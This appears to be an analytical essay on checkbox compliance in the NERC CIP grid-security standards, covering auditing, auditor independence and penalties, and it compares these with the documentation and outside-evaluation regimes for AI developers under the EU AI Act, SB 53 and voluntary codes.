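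Few organisations do any repetitive task that well, and getting from ten misses to none can be expensive. The spending may not improve security much, because the last few misses are not necessarily the dangerous ones. The 35-day deadline applies equally to a minor program that has never needed a security patch and to the software that opens circuit breakers. A participant who had worked as an auditor, implementer, consultant and drafter called the patch rule probably the industry's biggest waste of time. Many suppliers don't distinguish security patches from ordinary updates, so staff have to sort them within 35 days and document that they did. Thirteen participants wanted longer deadlines for work of this kind.

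Tom Alrich (2017), a consultant on the standards, argued in *The Biggest Problem with NERC CIP* that the greater harm is to a utility's priorities. He imagined a utility that ranks threats by the damage they could do and spends its budget from the top of the list down. Once the standards apply, the risk of violating each requirement goes to the top, because managers will do almost anything to avoid a fine. In his hypothetical ranking, phishing, which the standards did not address, might drop from first place to 44th. Alrich also passed on informal estimates that about half of what utilities spent on compliance went on paperwork, though he conceded that such figures are very subjective.

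One reader replied that other laws and companies' own policies would require paperwork anyway, and that almost all the CIP requirements correspond to ordinary areas of security work. Alrich had already accepted part of this, writing that checking for patches every 35 days is clearly safer than checking every three months. They disagree about what else the utility could have done with the time, and neither had data on that.

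### Secure on paper

A precise rule can also become outdated, and following it carefully may then do harm. Sixteen participants in the Sahin study raised this problem, and one gave the password rules as an example. CIP-007 requires passwords to have at least eight characters, include at least three character types (capitals, lowercase letters, digits and symbols), and be changed at least every 15 months.

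"Summer24" satisfies the rule on length and character types, although it is among the first passwords an attacker would try. A passphrase of six random lowercase words separated by spaces fails because it contains only two types of character. If the words come from a list of 7,776, as in one common method, there are about 36 million times as many possible phrases as possible eight-character passwords. Adding one capital letter would make the phrase compliant, so the participant slightly overstated the problem in saying that the standards don't allow such passphrases, but the rule does nothing to encourage them.

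Forced password changes also have drawbacks, because people tend to change the old password slightly or write the new one down. NIST's digital identity guidelines advised against both routine changes and rules on character types in 2017, and the 2025 revision prohibits them for the federal services it covers. CIP-007-7 keeps both, and FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved it in a package of 11 revised standards. They take effect in 2028, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026). But the password rules apply only where a password is the sole protection, so a utility can avoid them by adding a second check, such as a code from a separate device, if its equipment supports one.

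Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, in *Compliance Cautions* (2020), searched for problems like this systematically. Six researchers divided up three standards: the US tax agency's rules for protecting tax data, the payment-card industry's rules for card data, and CIP-007-6. They read each one line by line and asked what could go wrong at an organisation that followed the text exactly and did nothing more. They found 148 issues, with 81 in the tax standard, 46 in the card standard and 21 in the grid standard. They then showed 49 of the issues, weighted towards the most serious, to four experts who worked with the standards. The experts confirmed 36, considered 10 plausible and rejected three.

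Very little of this confirmation concerns the grid. The one expert on CIP-007-6, who had helped write the CIP standards, reviewed nine issues. He confirmed one, rejected one and called the other seven plausible. He also pointed out that other CIP standards, which the researchers had deliberately excluded, help fill the gaps. The researchers rated CIP-007-6 the strongest of the three standards, although it had 21 issues among 79 controls, about the same rate as the tax standard's 81 among 309.

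He confirmed that utilities have to keep security logs for only 90 days, while a skilled intruder can go unnoticed for years. A utility could solve this by sending its logs to a separate device with more storage. According to the expert, most owners are unwilling to do so, partly because the device would be one more thing that an attacker could exploit and that could lead to a penalty. The card standard contained a similar disincentive. It had assessors carry out extra checks on certain protections only if the company had installed them, so a company that left them out could not fail those checks. Stevens and colleagues considered that clause a low risk, but both cases resemble the exercise that Ladendorff's interviewee could not get past the compliance department, because doing more for security would have given the auditor more to find.

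All four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists. An organization can do well in such an audit and still have poor security. For example, the retailer Target passed its card-industry audit in September 2013 and suffered a massive data breach that November.

### When measuring one task harms another

Economists have a standard model of this problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, used the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. Teachers are supposed to teach basic skills, which tests measure, and curiosity and creative thinking, which tests largely don't measure. If a school pays for scores, its teachers may work harder, but they may also spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking so they can spend more on basic skills.

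A utility's measured task is the work that ends up in an auditor's file. The unmeasured one is whatever else makes the grid safer, such as looking for signs of an intruder or working out how someone might attack a particular substation. A regulator can attach rewards and penalties only to the measured task, and has to decide how strong to make them. In the simplest case, where the measurement is free of error, the best strength α is

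α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more on the unmeasured one. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task adds to the burden of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes more burdensome as the utility does more of it. The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the number of hours of unmeasured work the utility drops for every hour it adds to the measured work.

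Suppose an extra hour of documented work is worth $100 to the public and an extra hour of undocumented security work is worth $150. If each extra hour of documented work takes half an hour from security work, the best incentive is $100 minus the $75 of lost security work, or $25 per hour. If it takes a full hour, the result is −$50, and the regulator would do better not to reward the documented work at all. When measurement is imperfect and the agent dislikes risk, the full formula divides this result by a number greater than one, bringing the incentive closer to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also proved that if the unmeasured task is essential and the agent can switch hours freely between the two tasks, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no incentive for performance.

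C₁₂ can also be negative, which means that work on one task makes the other easier. A utility that compiles an accurate list of its equipment for the auditor also gives its security team a list of what to defend. If every hour of documented work led to an extra 12 minutes of the other kind, the best incentive in the example would be 100 + 30, or $130. Stronger enforcement of such a requirement would increase both kinds of work.

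Stronger incentives also do no harm when the agent wasn't doing any unmeasured work to begin with. The model assumes that the agent does some of this work without being paid for it, as many teachers do, and a utility that cares about outages will too. But if a utility was doing nothing about security, a strict rule can only improve its security.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one worker and the rest to another. Many utilities have separate compliance staff, but 16 of Sahin's 22 participants said that utilities still take people from other work when an audit approaches. This suggests that the separation often fails when it is most needed. Alrich noted that even when the budgets are separate, a senior manager adds them up and may cut one because the other has grown.

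### Why people still want the documents

Auditors need records. According to Stevens and colleagues, an on-site audit of a utility typically lasts a week and takes place every three years. Over three years, the utility in the earlier example would have carried out about 31,000 checks. No auditor can watch them all, and seeing one good day shows little about the other thousand or so days. Records also help investigators work out what happened after an attack.

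The other argument is about fairness. Eight of Sahin's participants said that the standards need to be prescriptive so that utilities and auditors understand them in the same way. One who had worked on both sides said that the problem with less prescriptive standards is "subjectivity", because a utility that disagrees with its auditor doesn't want to go to court. A dated log that matches the text of the rule protects the utility from an auditor who has different ideas about security or doesn't know the equipment.

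The utilities' experience with looser rules supports this. Most newer standards state an objective and leave the method open, and 14 participants said such rules could be hard on utilities. CIP-013, which covers risks from suppliers, requires a plan but gives few details about its contents. One participant said NERC was finding that a lot of utilities had not put such a plan into practice. Six said audits under these standards were more complicated and exhausting because auditors and utilities interpreted the wording differently. Seven said small utilities in particular need step-by-step instructions because they can't afford the staff to design their own solutions.

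Sahin and colleagues propose a compromise in which the binding rule states the objective and an optional set of detailed steps shows one way to meet it. A small utility could follow the steps, and a large one could use another method that worked equally well. That would help with outdated rules, since nobody would have to use eight-character passwords. It would do less to reduce paperwork, because a utility that chose its own method would have to document why that method was just as good.

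The defence of documents is convincing, but it doesn't justify every kind of document. CIP-007-6 lists two sorts of evidence about patching: a record exported from the equipment or from patch-management software, and a plan explaining why a patch has not been installed yet. Both protect the utility from an arbitrary auditor, but only the export is difficult to produce without installing the patch.

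### What AI developers have to write down

AI developers face the same choice between evidence their work produces and descriptions of that work. The main documents are as follows.

| Document | Main contents | Entry that is hardest to fill in without doing the work |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for high-risk systems (EU AI Act) | Purpose, design, training data, human oversight, risk management, testing | Test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible |
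| Technical documentation for general-purpose AI models (EU AI Act) | Architecture, size, training data, computing power, energy use; for the most powerful models, evaluations and adversarial testing | Evaluation results |
| Safety and security model report (the EU's voluntary code of practice) | Risks identified, measures taken, and the reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable | Conditions under which that judgement would no longer hold |
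| Transparency report (SB 53) | Intended uses and restrictions; for large developers, summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | The extent to which outside evaluators took part |
| Model card (voluntary) | Intended use, training data, performance, limitations | Performance broken down by group or condition |

Much of the rest is description that a competent writer could supply after a meeting with the engineers. The required risk summaries can also be brief. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a company can write a vague summary that contains nothing false.

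Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact least often. Automated drafting is probably part of the reason. One of Hugging Face's widely used training tools can generate a draft card that lists the training settings but has "More information needed" under headings such as intended uses and limitations. Many people publish this draft unchanged, leaving out information that would help someone decide whether the model is safe to use.

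These cards are voluntary, and hobbyists write many of them, so they are weak evidence of what a large company will file when the law requires it. The legal filings are harder to study because developers have to give authorities the technical documentation the EU requires only on request and don't have to publish it, and the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

Company accounts provide a longer record of compulsory disclosure. In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence (2017) found that US companies' annual reports became longer, more repetitive and less specific between 1996 and 2013, with more text carried over from the year before. New requirements on three topics, one of which was the risks facing the company, accounted for nearly all of the extra length. Lawyers have good reasons to reuse wording that has never caused trouble,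 and the same reasons will apply to AI risk reports once a few have passed without objection.

### When AI writes the paperwork

Sahin and colleagues recommend much more automation. Twelve of their participants wanted simpler ways to collect evidence, much of which people still assemble by hand in spreadsheets and Word documents. The researchers mention existing software that checks a utility's network boundary against the rules, and suggest research on "AI-driven reporting systems". If AI cut the consultant's 2,000 hours to 200, the utility would have 1,800 hours for other work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the measured task would take less time away from the unmeasured one.

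The benefit depends on what the AI does. An AI system could review patches by comparing each new one with the equipment on site, and its record would reflect work it had done. It could do all 10,400 checks a year without lapses from boredom, which would make zero tolerance a more reasonable demand. But a utility could instead have it write ten convincing reviews a year without comparing anything. Until recently, an auditor might have noticed that one utility's reviews discussed particular devices while another's just said "reviewed". A language model with access to the equipment list can add those details to either utility's reviews.

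AI therefore makes any written record a weaker sign of good work. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), by Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert, provides some evidence of this from job applications on Freelancer.com, a website for contract work. Before large language models, employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers who tailored their application to the job. Afterwards they were not, presumably because anyone could now send a tailored application. An auditor who had relied on thoughtful, specific risk assessments would face the same problem.

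AI tools can also do security work without leaving enough of a record for an auditor to examine. Eric Swidey warned of this in the trade publication Utility Dive, writing about CIP-015, a standard that requires utilities to monitor traffic inside their networks by October 2028. A monitoring system might flag 10,000 events a day, and an AI tool might reduce them to 500 that deserve attention. An auditor could then ask why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, and Swidey thinks most utilities would have no answer. He recommends that the tools record every decision as they make it, have a second system challenge it, and store the result where nobody can alter it.

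Swidey's company sells products for this kind of problem, and the article gives no example of a utility failing an audit because of the problem. The recommendations could also create a new checkbox. A complete trace of a neural network's calculations would run to millions of numbers. It would satisfy a requirement to keep a trace but explain nothing to the person reading it. A better check would be to plant known attacks in the traffic and count how many the tool dismisses.

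When regulators receive more polished documents, they would learn more from evidence that originates outside the text than from demanding longer documents, which a language model can easily write. Such evidence could be files exported directly from the equipment, or a conversation in which an engineer has to explain the decision without notes. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be the raw results of its safety tests and enough access for someone else to repeat a few of them. Outside evidence is even more important if the developer uses the model under assessment to help write its own risk report.

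AI also reduces the work of reading compliance records. A regulator could use it to compare all of a utility's patch reviews, rather than a sample, with the suppliers' release dates and the records on the devices. It could also search hundreds of AI risk reports for paragraphs that companies had copied from one another. These checks would expose a false record only if the regulator had independent evidence to compare it with. If the company supplied both the report and the data behind it, it could use AI to make the two agree.

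## Audits and whom the auditor answers to

Most of the people who check an electric utility's records are auditors from the six regional entities. What auditors catch depends on how much they get to see, how well they understand it, and who hires them. Utilities don't choose their CIP auditors, but AI companies usually choose their assessors.

### A CIP audit from first notice to final report

One regional entity, based in Ohio, sets out its calendar in ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Engagement Timelines* (2025). The main steps are as follows.

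| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| 270 days before the audit opens | The regional entity tells the utility that it has selected it |
| 170 days before | The audit team reviews the utility's risks and decides what to examine |
| 120 days before | The regional entity sends the formal notification |
| 105 days before | The utility returns its lists of equipment, staff and other items |
| 90 days before | The team tells the utility which items it has sampled |
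| 60 days before | The utility hands in all its evidence |
| Opening day | The team gives its opening presentation, on site or remotely |
| 7 to 14 days later | The team finishes reviewing the evidence and tells the utility where it stands |
| 100 days after that | The utility and NERC receive the final report |

The whole process takes a little over a year. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Evidence Request Tool User Guide* (2026) describes the evidence request as a spreadsheet with two levels. At the first level, the utility lists its sites, devices, staff, security incidents and purchases, and supplies its written procedures. The auditors pick items from those lists, and sometimes particular dates. At the second level, they ask for proof that the utility applied the rules to those items. The proof might be a signed patch review for one device in one month, and the utility has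 30 days to find it.

Nine months' notice rules out surprise. That matters less than it would in a restaurant inspection, because the auditors ask mostly about past years, and a utility that skipped its patch review last March can't go back and do it. The utility could forge a record of the review, but that would be fraud and not just box-ticking. Notice weakens in-person checks more, since staff have time to fix a broken lock or learn a procedure they should already know.

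Random sampling can also easily miss rare failures. The utility in the last section missed about 31 of its 31,000 checks over three years, or 0.1%. If auditors looked at 100 of those checks at random, they would have roughly a 10% chance of finding even one miss. If the utility had skipped a tenth of its checks, a sample of the same size would almost certainly include a skipped one. A clean audit is therefore decent evidence that a utility isn't neglecting a task on a large scale, but weak evidence that it has no rare failures, including dangerous ones. But NERC's *Sampling Handbook* (2015) also covers non-statistical sampling, which lets an auditor who suspects a particular substation look there first.

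Checking more records doesn't help if the records don't reflect real work. Site visits and interviews give auditors a better chance of finding this out, since an engineer who did the work can explain it. But nine of the participants Sahin and colleagues interviewed described mock audits, which may help someone who didn't do the work sound convincing. Utilities see audits differently. One participant called an audit "more of a legal proceeding", in which a badly chosen remark can send the auditor down a path that is hard to reverse.

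For each requirement, the auditors record either no finding or a potential noncompliance, unless the requirement doesn't apply or an enforcement case is already open. Potential noncompliances go to enforcement staff. According to ReliabilityFirst's *More about Compliance Monitoring*, the auditors can also add recommendations, positive observations and "areas of concern". An area of concern is a practice that violates no requirement but that the auditor considers deficient. This is the closest the process comes to a finding of checkbox compliance, but the utility doesn't have to act on it.

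### What auditors know about the equipment

An auditor needs to understand a plant to notice that a practice is legal but unsafe. Sixteen of the 22 participants in Sahin's study said some auditors came from office computing and lacked essential knowledge of operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Utilities then had to spend audit time teaching them. One participant complained that such auditors "think that because they know a firewall", they understand industrial control systems.

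Waiting six months to patch an office computer usually looks like neglect, but the same delay may be the safer choice for a turbine controller. An auditor who can't tell these cases apart can only check the dates in the file against the text of the rule, so weak expertise pushes an audit towards box-ticking even when the auditor is honest and hard-working.

Four of the 22 participants described auditors who hunted for violations, and two of them used the phrase "gotcha game" for audits decided by technicalities of wording. One of the two said that punishing small things only makes people want to hide what they are doing. Four is a small number, and most of the sample had been on the utility's side of audits, where a justified finding can easily feel like a technicality. The complaint about auditors' expertise is harder to dismiss, because some of the participants who made similar points had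 been auditors. One former auditor said that colleagues who didn't understand the systems were the hardest to convince.

### Auditing by risk

To avoid uniform, line-by-line auditing, NERC concentrates on the areas where a failure would do the most harm. Its *Risk-Based Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Program* has regional entities adjust how often and how deeply they examine each company. MRO, the regional entity for much of the Midwest, writes an oversight plan for every company and chooses among audits, shorter spot checks and self-certifications. A big control centre might get an on-site audit, while a small wind farm certifies its own compliance.

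Every year NERC also publishes the risks it wants regional entities to put first. The plan for 2027, dated November 2026, has five of these "risk elements", down from seven. As Ampyx Cyber describes it, the plan merges remote connections, suppliers and physical security into one element called Security, and adds large new electricity users to an element on the changing grid. NERC does not expect any one audit to cover every element or every requirement listed. The plan lists CIP-007's patching requirement but not its password rules, which the last section discussed. Utilities must still follow the password rules, but auditors now have less reason to check them.

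A published list of priorities might lead utilities to neglect everything else. That would be reasonable if the priorities are right, and regional entities can still examine areas that aren't on the list.

The main objection to risk-based auditing is that it depends on the auditor's judgement. Twelve of Sahin's participants saw promise in the approach, while six raised difficulties. One, who had worked as an auditor, said that people without experience in the industry can't tell whether a utility is right to call a risk negligible. Another asked what an auditor would accept as evidence in a risk assessment. A utility can prove that it reviewed a patch on 3 March, but it is less clear how it would prove that ignoring the patch was sensible.

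The problem is worse when a rule requires a company to write and carry out a plan. Alrich (2017), in *Some Heretical Thoughts*, discussed two such standards, CIP-013 on suppliers and CIP-014 on the physical security of important substations. An auditor of either has to decide whether the plan is good and whether the company carried it out well. Alrich saw no way to do this without "a tremendous amount of judgment", and expected auditors to avoid it by offering advice and recording areas of concern instead of violations. He thought this fairer than letting a company's fate depend on one auditor's opinion, but worried that managers would cut security budgets once the rules began to feel voluntary.

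He suggested that regional entities review plans before companies carry them out. But an auditor who has approved a plan would find it hard to fault that plan later, so the auditing standards that NERC follows discourage such advice. Withholding advice can also discourage security improvements. Alrich described a large utility that would probably never build an $80 million security system for its key substations, because its regional entity refused to say whether the system would help or hurt the utility's compliance.

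### Who pays the auditor

An auditor with wide discretion can do more good than one with a checklist, but can also do a client bigger favours. NERC's auditors have little reason to do so. NERC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Manual* (2020) notes that federal law requires NERC and the regional entities to be independent of the companies they oversee. A utility can object to a member of the audit team, but its location largely decides which regional entity audits it. Charges spread across electricity users fund NERC and the regional entities, under budgets that FERC approves, so a lenient auditor wins no extra business. NERC also audits each regional entity at least once every five years, and FERC audits a few utilities itself.

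In many other industries, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client to one who doesn't, and over time this can force honest auditors out of the market even if nobody offers a bribe. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested how much this matters in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, and published their results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

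Since 1996, under a court order, Gujarat had required yearly environmental audits of its more polluting plants. Each plant hired a private auditor, who measured its emissions and sent a report to the state's pollution control board. Working with the board, the researchers randomly split 473 plants into two groups for two years. The 240 plants in the comparison group kept hiring their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from technical colleges then repeated a random selection of the measurements ("back-checks"), and the auditors knew this would happen. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

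The researchers also repeated measurements at comparison plants to check how honest the ordinary audits were. Auditors reported that 7% of those plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust from smokestacks, but the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors decided on the result first and then wrote down a number to match.

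Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. Some auditors worked under both the old and new arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully on the plants assigned to them under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest people with honest ones. Pollution also fell by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board once it had accurate reports.

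### What others could copy

The researchers made all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Random assignment without back-checks might have produced auditors who were independent but lazy. Back-checks without a fair fee might also have failed, because plants had often been paying less than a proper audit cost. The board adopted random assignment for its regular scheme in 2015, but copying one part of the experiment may not produce the full effect.

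Random assignment is easy to copy wherever there are enough qualified auditors, and a regulator can fund a central pool by charging the companies it regulates. Back-checks are harder to copy. They worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same smokestack and compare the two readings, and because the law set a numerical limit. There is no comparable measurement for the quality of a supplier-risk plan. The researchers also had a regulator willing to open its own scheme to scrutiny, outside money to pay the auditors, and a law that already required the audits.

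Randomness seems to be less useful for deciding whom to inspect. In a second experiment in Gujarat, published in 2018, the same four economists had the board roughly double its inspections of some plants and choose the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly. Inspectors reached more of the extreme polluters when they chose the plants themselves. This supports NERC's tailoring of audits to risk, as long as the people who tailor them know the industry and gain nothing from leniency.

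The arrangements for assessing AI mostly resemble Gujarat's before the experiment, as this comparison shows.

| Assessment | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP audit | Largely fixed by location | Electricity users, through budgets FERC approves | NERC and FERC |
| Gujarat, usual scheme | The plant | The plant | Hardly anyone |
| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | A central pool | Engineers repeating some measurements |
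| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The company | The company | An accreditation body |
| EU notified body | The provider | The provider | A national authority |
| Outside tests of frontier models | Usually the developer | The developer or donors | Seldom anyone |

### Self-assessment in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must complete a "conformity assessment" before selling a high-risk AI system. Most providers can do it themselves. A company that sells software for hiring, grading students or scoring borrowers examines its own quality system and technical documentation, decides that they meet the Act's requirements, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. The same procedure applies to AI used in law enforcement, border control and the safety of the electricity supply.

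The provider of a biometric system, such as face recognition, may assess the system itself if it has fully applied the official European technical standards. Otherwise, the provider must use an outside assessor called a notified body. AI inside products such as medical devices follows the product's existing assessment procedure, which often already involves a notified body.

The Act allows self-assessment because, according to its preamble, outside certifiers don't yet have enough experience with AI. That is a sensible reason to start slowly, since assessors who don't know the field may charge a fee and add little, as the utilities' complaints suggest. The European Commission can later require outside certification by notified bodies for more kinds of system.

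A notified body still has a conflict of interest, because the provider chooses and pays it. For example, the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of the French company Poly Implant Prothèse for years while the company sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone. The company knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the evidence. In 2017, the EU's highest court held that the rules then in force had given notified bodies no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants. EU medical device rules adopted that year require an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

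### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

The implant case also shows the limits of certifying only a management system, as ISO/IEC 42001 does. An applicant decides which of its activities the certificate will cover and lists the controls that apply, giving reasons for any it leaves out. An auditor reads the documents, then uses interviews and samples to check whether the applicant follows them. The auditor might confirm that the applicant assesses the impact of each new AI system and that a named manager signs the assessment, but the audit largely doesn't cover whether the manager was right to approve a particular system.

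Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that the auditing firm Schellman had certified it under the standard. Such certificates cover a company's management system, so this one does not show that Claude passed a safety test. Anthropic hired Schellman, as is normal for ISO certificates. As safeguards, certifiers may not consult on systems they certify, and accreditation bodies sometimes observe audits. But watching an auditor for a day is a weaker check than repeating the audit independently, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

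### Outside evaluators of frontier models

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any. An earlier draft would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers removed that requirement. The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further for the most powerful models. Companies that sign it commit to outside evaluations, by evaluators they choose, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have looked for a qualified evaluator and found none.

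Refusing a developer's money makes an auditor only partly independent. METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced models can do, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free access and computing credits. It still needs a developer's permission to see an unreleased model. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it received unusually detailed information about the model's training. In return, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the report before METR could publish it. METR disclosed this condition, and there is no sign that OpenAI changed METR's conclusions. Still, an evaluator that depends on a company for access to its next model has a reason to keep the company happy, much as Gujarat's auditors did.

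Gujarat's back-checks would in some ways be easier to run on AI, because a smokestack's emissions vary from day to day, while a developer can keep a fixed copy of a model for a second team to test with the same questions. Regulators could assign evaluators at random from an approved list, pay them from a levy on developers and have another team repeat a tenth of the tests. The practical obstacles are the small number of qualified evaluators and the developers' trade secrets. Back-checks would also do little for the parts of an audit that involve judgement, such as whether a company took its own warning signs seriously.

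Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a market of private regulators. Governments would license them and set the results they must achieve, and each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of them. Competition might produce better methods than a government could design. It might also let companies shop for the most lenient regulator, and the proposal relies on the government to revoke the licences of regulators that let too much harm through. That works for frequent harms, but when the risk is a catastrophe that may never happen, a lax regulator's record could look perfect for years.

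Illinois's SB 315 will require a yearly independent audit, but formal independence is not enough, since Gujarat's auditors were also third parties. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem" as it implements SB 53. A bill that Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced there on 7 December 2026, co-sponsored by California's attorney general, would go much further. AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would add embedded evaluators and tougher enforcement to SB 53 and lower its compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the figure the EU uses, according to Mowshowitz's *RTFB* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reports that the evaluators would be independent and stationed inside the companies. Mowshowitz strongly endorses the bill, on the expectation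 that lawmakers will fix its technical problems.

An evaluator embedded in an AI company for a year would be harder to mislead than a CIP auditor, because a utility can rehearse for a week of interviews. The evaluator could see which safety tests the company dropped as a launch date approached, and might hear about problems that nobody recorded.

Evaluators may grow too close to the people they sit beside. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied nearly 17,000 audits of factories in global supply chains and found that auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Some of those factories may have improved, but familiarity is also a plausible cause. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long faced the same problem with the resident inspectors it stations at nuclear plants. It employs the inspectors itself, recovers most of its costs through fees on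 the industry, and generally moves each inspector to another site within seven years.

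## Penalties, self-reports and incident reports

Most companies judge an auditor's finding partly by what it will cost them. The economist Gary Becker set out the usual reasoning in 1968. A company that cares only about money will comply if

p × F > C

Here p is the chance that the regulator discovers a violation, F is the penalty, and C is what the company saves by not complying. If a control costs $50,000 and the regulator discovers one violation in five, the penalty has to exceed $250,000.

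### The $10 million fine

In January 2019, NERC announced a $10 million settlement with a utility over 127 violations of the CIP standards. Steptoe's *As Cyberattacks Loom, So Does Regulators' Increased Scrutiny of Utilities' Cybersecurity Systems* notes that the amount was more than triple the previous record of $2.7 million. NERC withheld the company's name, but E&E News and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was Duke Energy, one of the largest power companies in the United States, according to SecurityWeek.

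Reed Smith's *NERC's enforcement power* (2019) lists violations including an inaccurate inventory of computer systems, a failure to follow documented procedures for changing equipment, and missed yearly security training. NERC rated 13 of the violations serious. In its notice of penalty, it blamed managers who took too little interest in the compliance programme, poor documents and training, and business units that did not communicate with one another. In E&E News' *Grid regulator hits utility with record $10M fine*, a former regulator called it "a culture problem" and was surprised by a failure on this scale so long after the standards became mandatory.

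The $10 million fine for 127 violations works out to about $79,000 per violation. Duke's 2018 revenue was about $24.5 billion, or $10 million roughly every three and a half hours. NERC could have asked for far more, since the maximum penalty was $1 million a day for each violation. A single violation lasting ten days could have led to a $10 million fine.

Whether a $79,000 fine deters a utility from leaving out a control depends on how much the utility would save. If it would save $20,000, the fine is enough if the utility expects to get caught more than a quarter of the time, but if it would save $200,000, the fine is too small even if the utility is certain to get caught. The $79,000 average is only a rough guide, because NERC negotiated one sum for all the violations and presumably gave the serious ones more weight.

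In practice the fine deters more than this arithmetic suggests. A utility caught without a required control still has to install it, so it saves only by delaying the expense. Putting off a $1 million control for two years, at a 7% annual cost of capital, saves about $140,000 plus the running costs. State regulators also usually let a utility recover reasonable security spending from its customers, while fines normally fall on shareholders. The accountants in Ladendorff's interviews, who preferred a likely $10,000 fine over millions in compliance costs, seem to have ignored both points. Their reasoning applies better to an independent power producer, which sells at market prices and can't simply add the cost to customers' bills.

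Sahin and colleagues interviewed 22 professionals. Seventeen considered financial penalties essential and 12 thought them too weak to ensure compliance, so at least seven held both views. One interviewee said that the Duke fine "definitely got the industry's attention", whether or not it was the right amount. Seven said the effect depended on a utility's size and resources, and one of them thought small utilities might care more than those with "deeper pockets".

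These opinions mostly concern utilities that break the rules, since one with a perfect file and weak security pays no fine at all.

### Reporting one's own violations

Utilities report most violations themselves, but an approaching audit often prompts them to, so a self-report is not necessarily a sign of honesty. In an April notice, NERC (2019) described a utility that found ten violations while preparing for a CIP audit and reported all ten. By then the utility had to assume the auditors might find them anyway.

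A utility that has found a violation will report it, if it cares only about money, when

R < p × F

where R is the penalty after a self-report. Suppose the full penalty is $100,000 and the regulator has a 20% chance of finding the violation unaided. Silence costs $20,000 on average, so reporting pays only if the regulator takes more than 80% off the penalty. Doubling every fine leaves the comparison unchanged, because both sides double. To get more reports, the regulator has to offer a bigger discount or get better at finding violations by itself.

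The utility also has to decide whether to look for violations, and searching costs money even when it finds nothing. If each discovery brings a substantial fine, the utility saves money by not looking. The department that cancelled the security exercise acted as though R were close to F.

NERC deals with this by not fining utilities for many small violations. Under its Find, Fix, Track and Report programme and a later track called Compliance Exceptions, a utility fixes a lower-risk problem and the regional entity closes the case. NERC said both programmes were meeting FERC's expectations, according to RTO Insider's *Notice of Penalty (NOP)*. Utilities whose internal controls satisfy their regional entity can also log minor violations and submit the log periodically instead of reporting each one separately.

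Crowell & Moring's *Delayed Self-Report and Poor Internal Controls Lead to Greater Penalties* (2019) describes a utility that faced a $356,000 penalty for a physical-security violation lasting 13 months. The utility reported the violation itself but received no credit for doing so because it waited too long.

Lenient treatment removes the fine but not all of the paperwork. Ten of Sahin's participants wanted regulators to stop penalising minor infractions and assess a utility's security as a whole. They complained that even one missed patch leads to a rigorous process. Seventeen said the standards violated most often were the ones that need constant upkeep, including the patching standard, CIP-007. A large number of self-reports may therefore show only that utilities are good at finding late patch reviews.

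### Keeping violators' names secret

NERC never intended to name the company that paid the $10 million fine, but the press identified it as Duke. In a letter opposing a freedom-of-information request, NERC (2019) argued that its full penalty notices contained information that could endanger a utility's security. A list of companies that have trouble protecting their systems would be useful to an attacker, especially while the problems remain, as was the case with Duke, whose settlement covered violations it was still fixing.

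Michael Mabee, who campaigns on grid security, took the opposite side in comments to FERC. Mabee (2019) asked it to publish the violators' names and the unredacted settlement, arguing that secrecy raised "significant public interest concerns". Customers and state regulators can't put pressure on a company they can't identify. Publicity was also part of the deterrent, since the participant who said the Duke fine had got the industry's attention knew which company it was and roughly what it had done.

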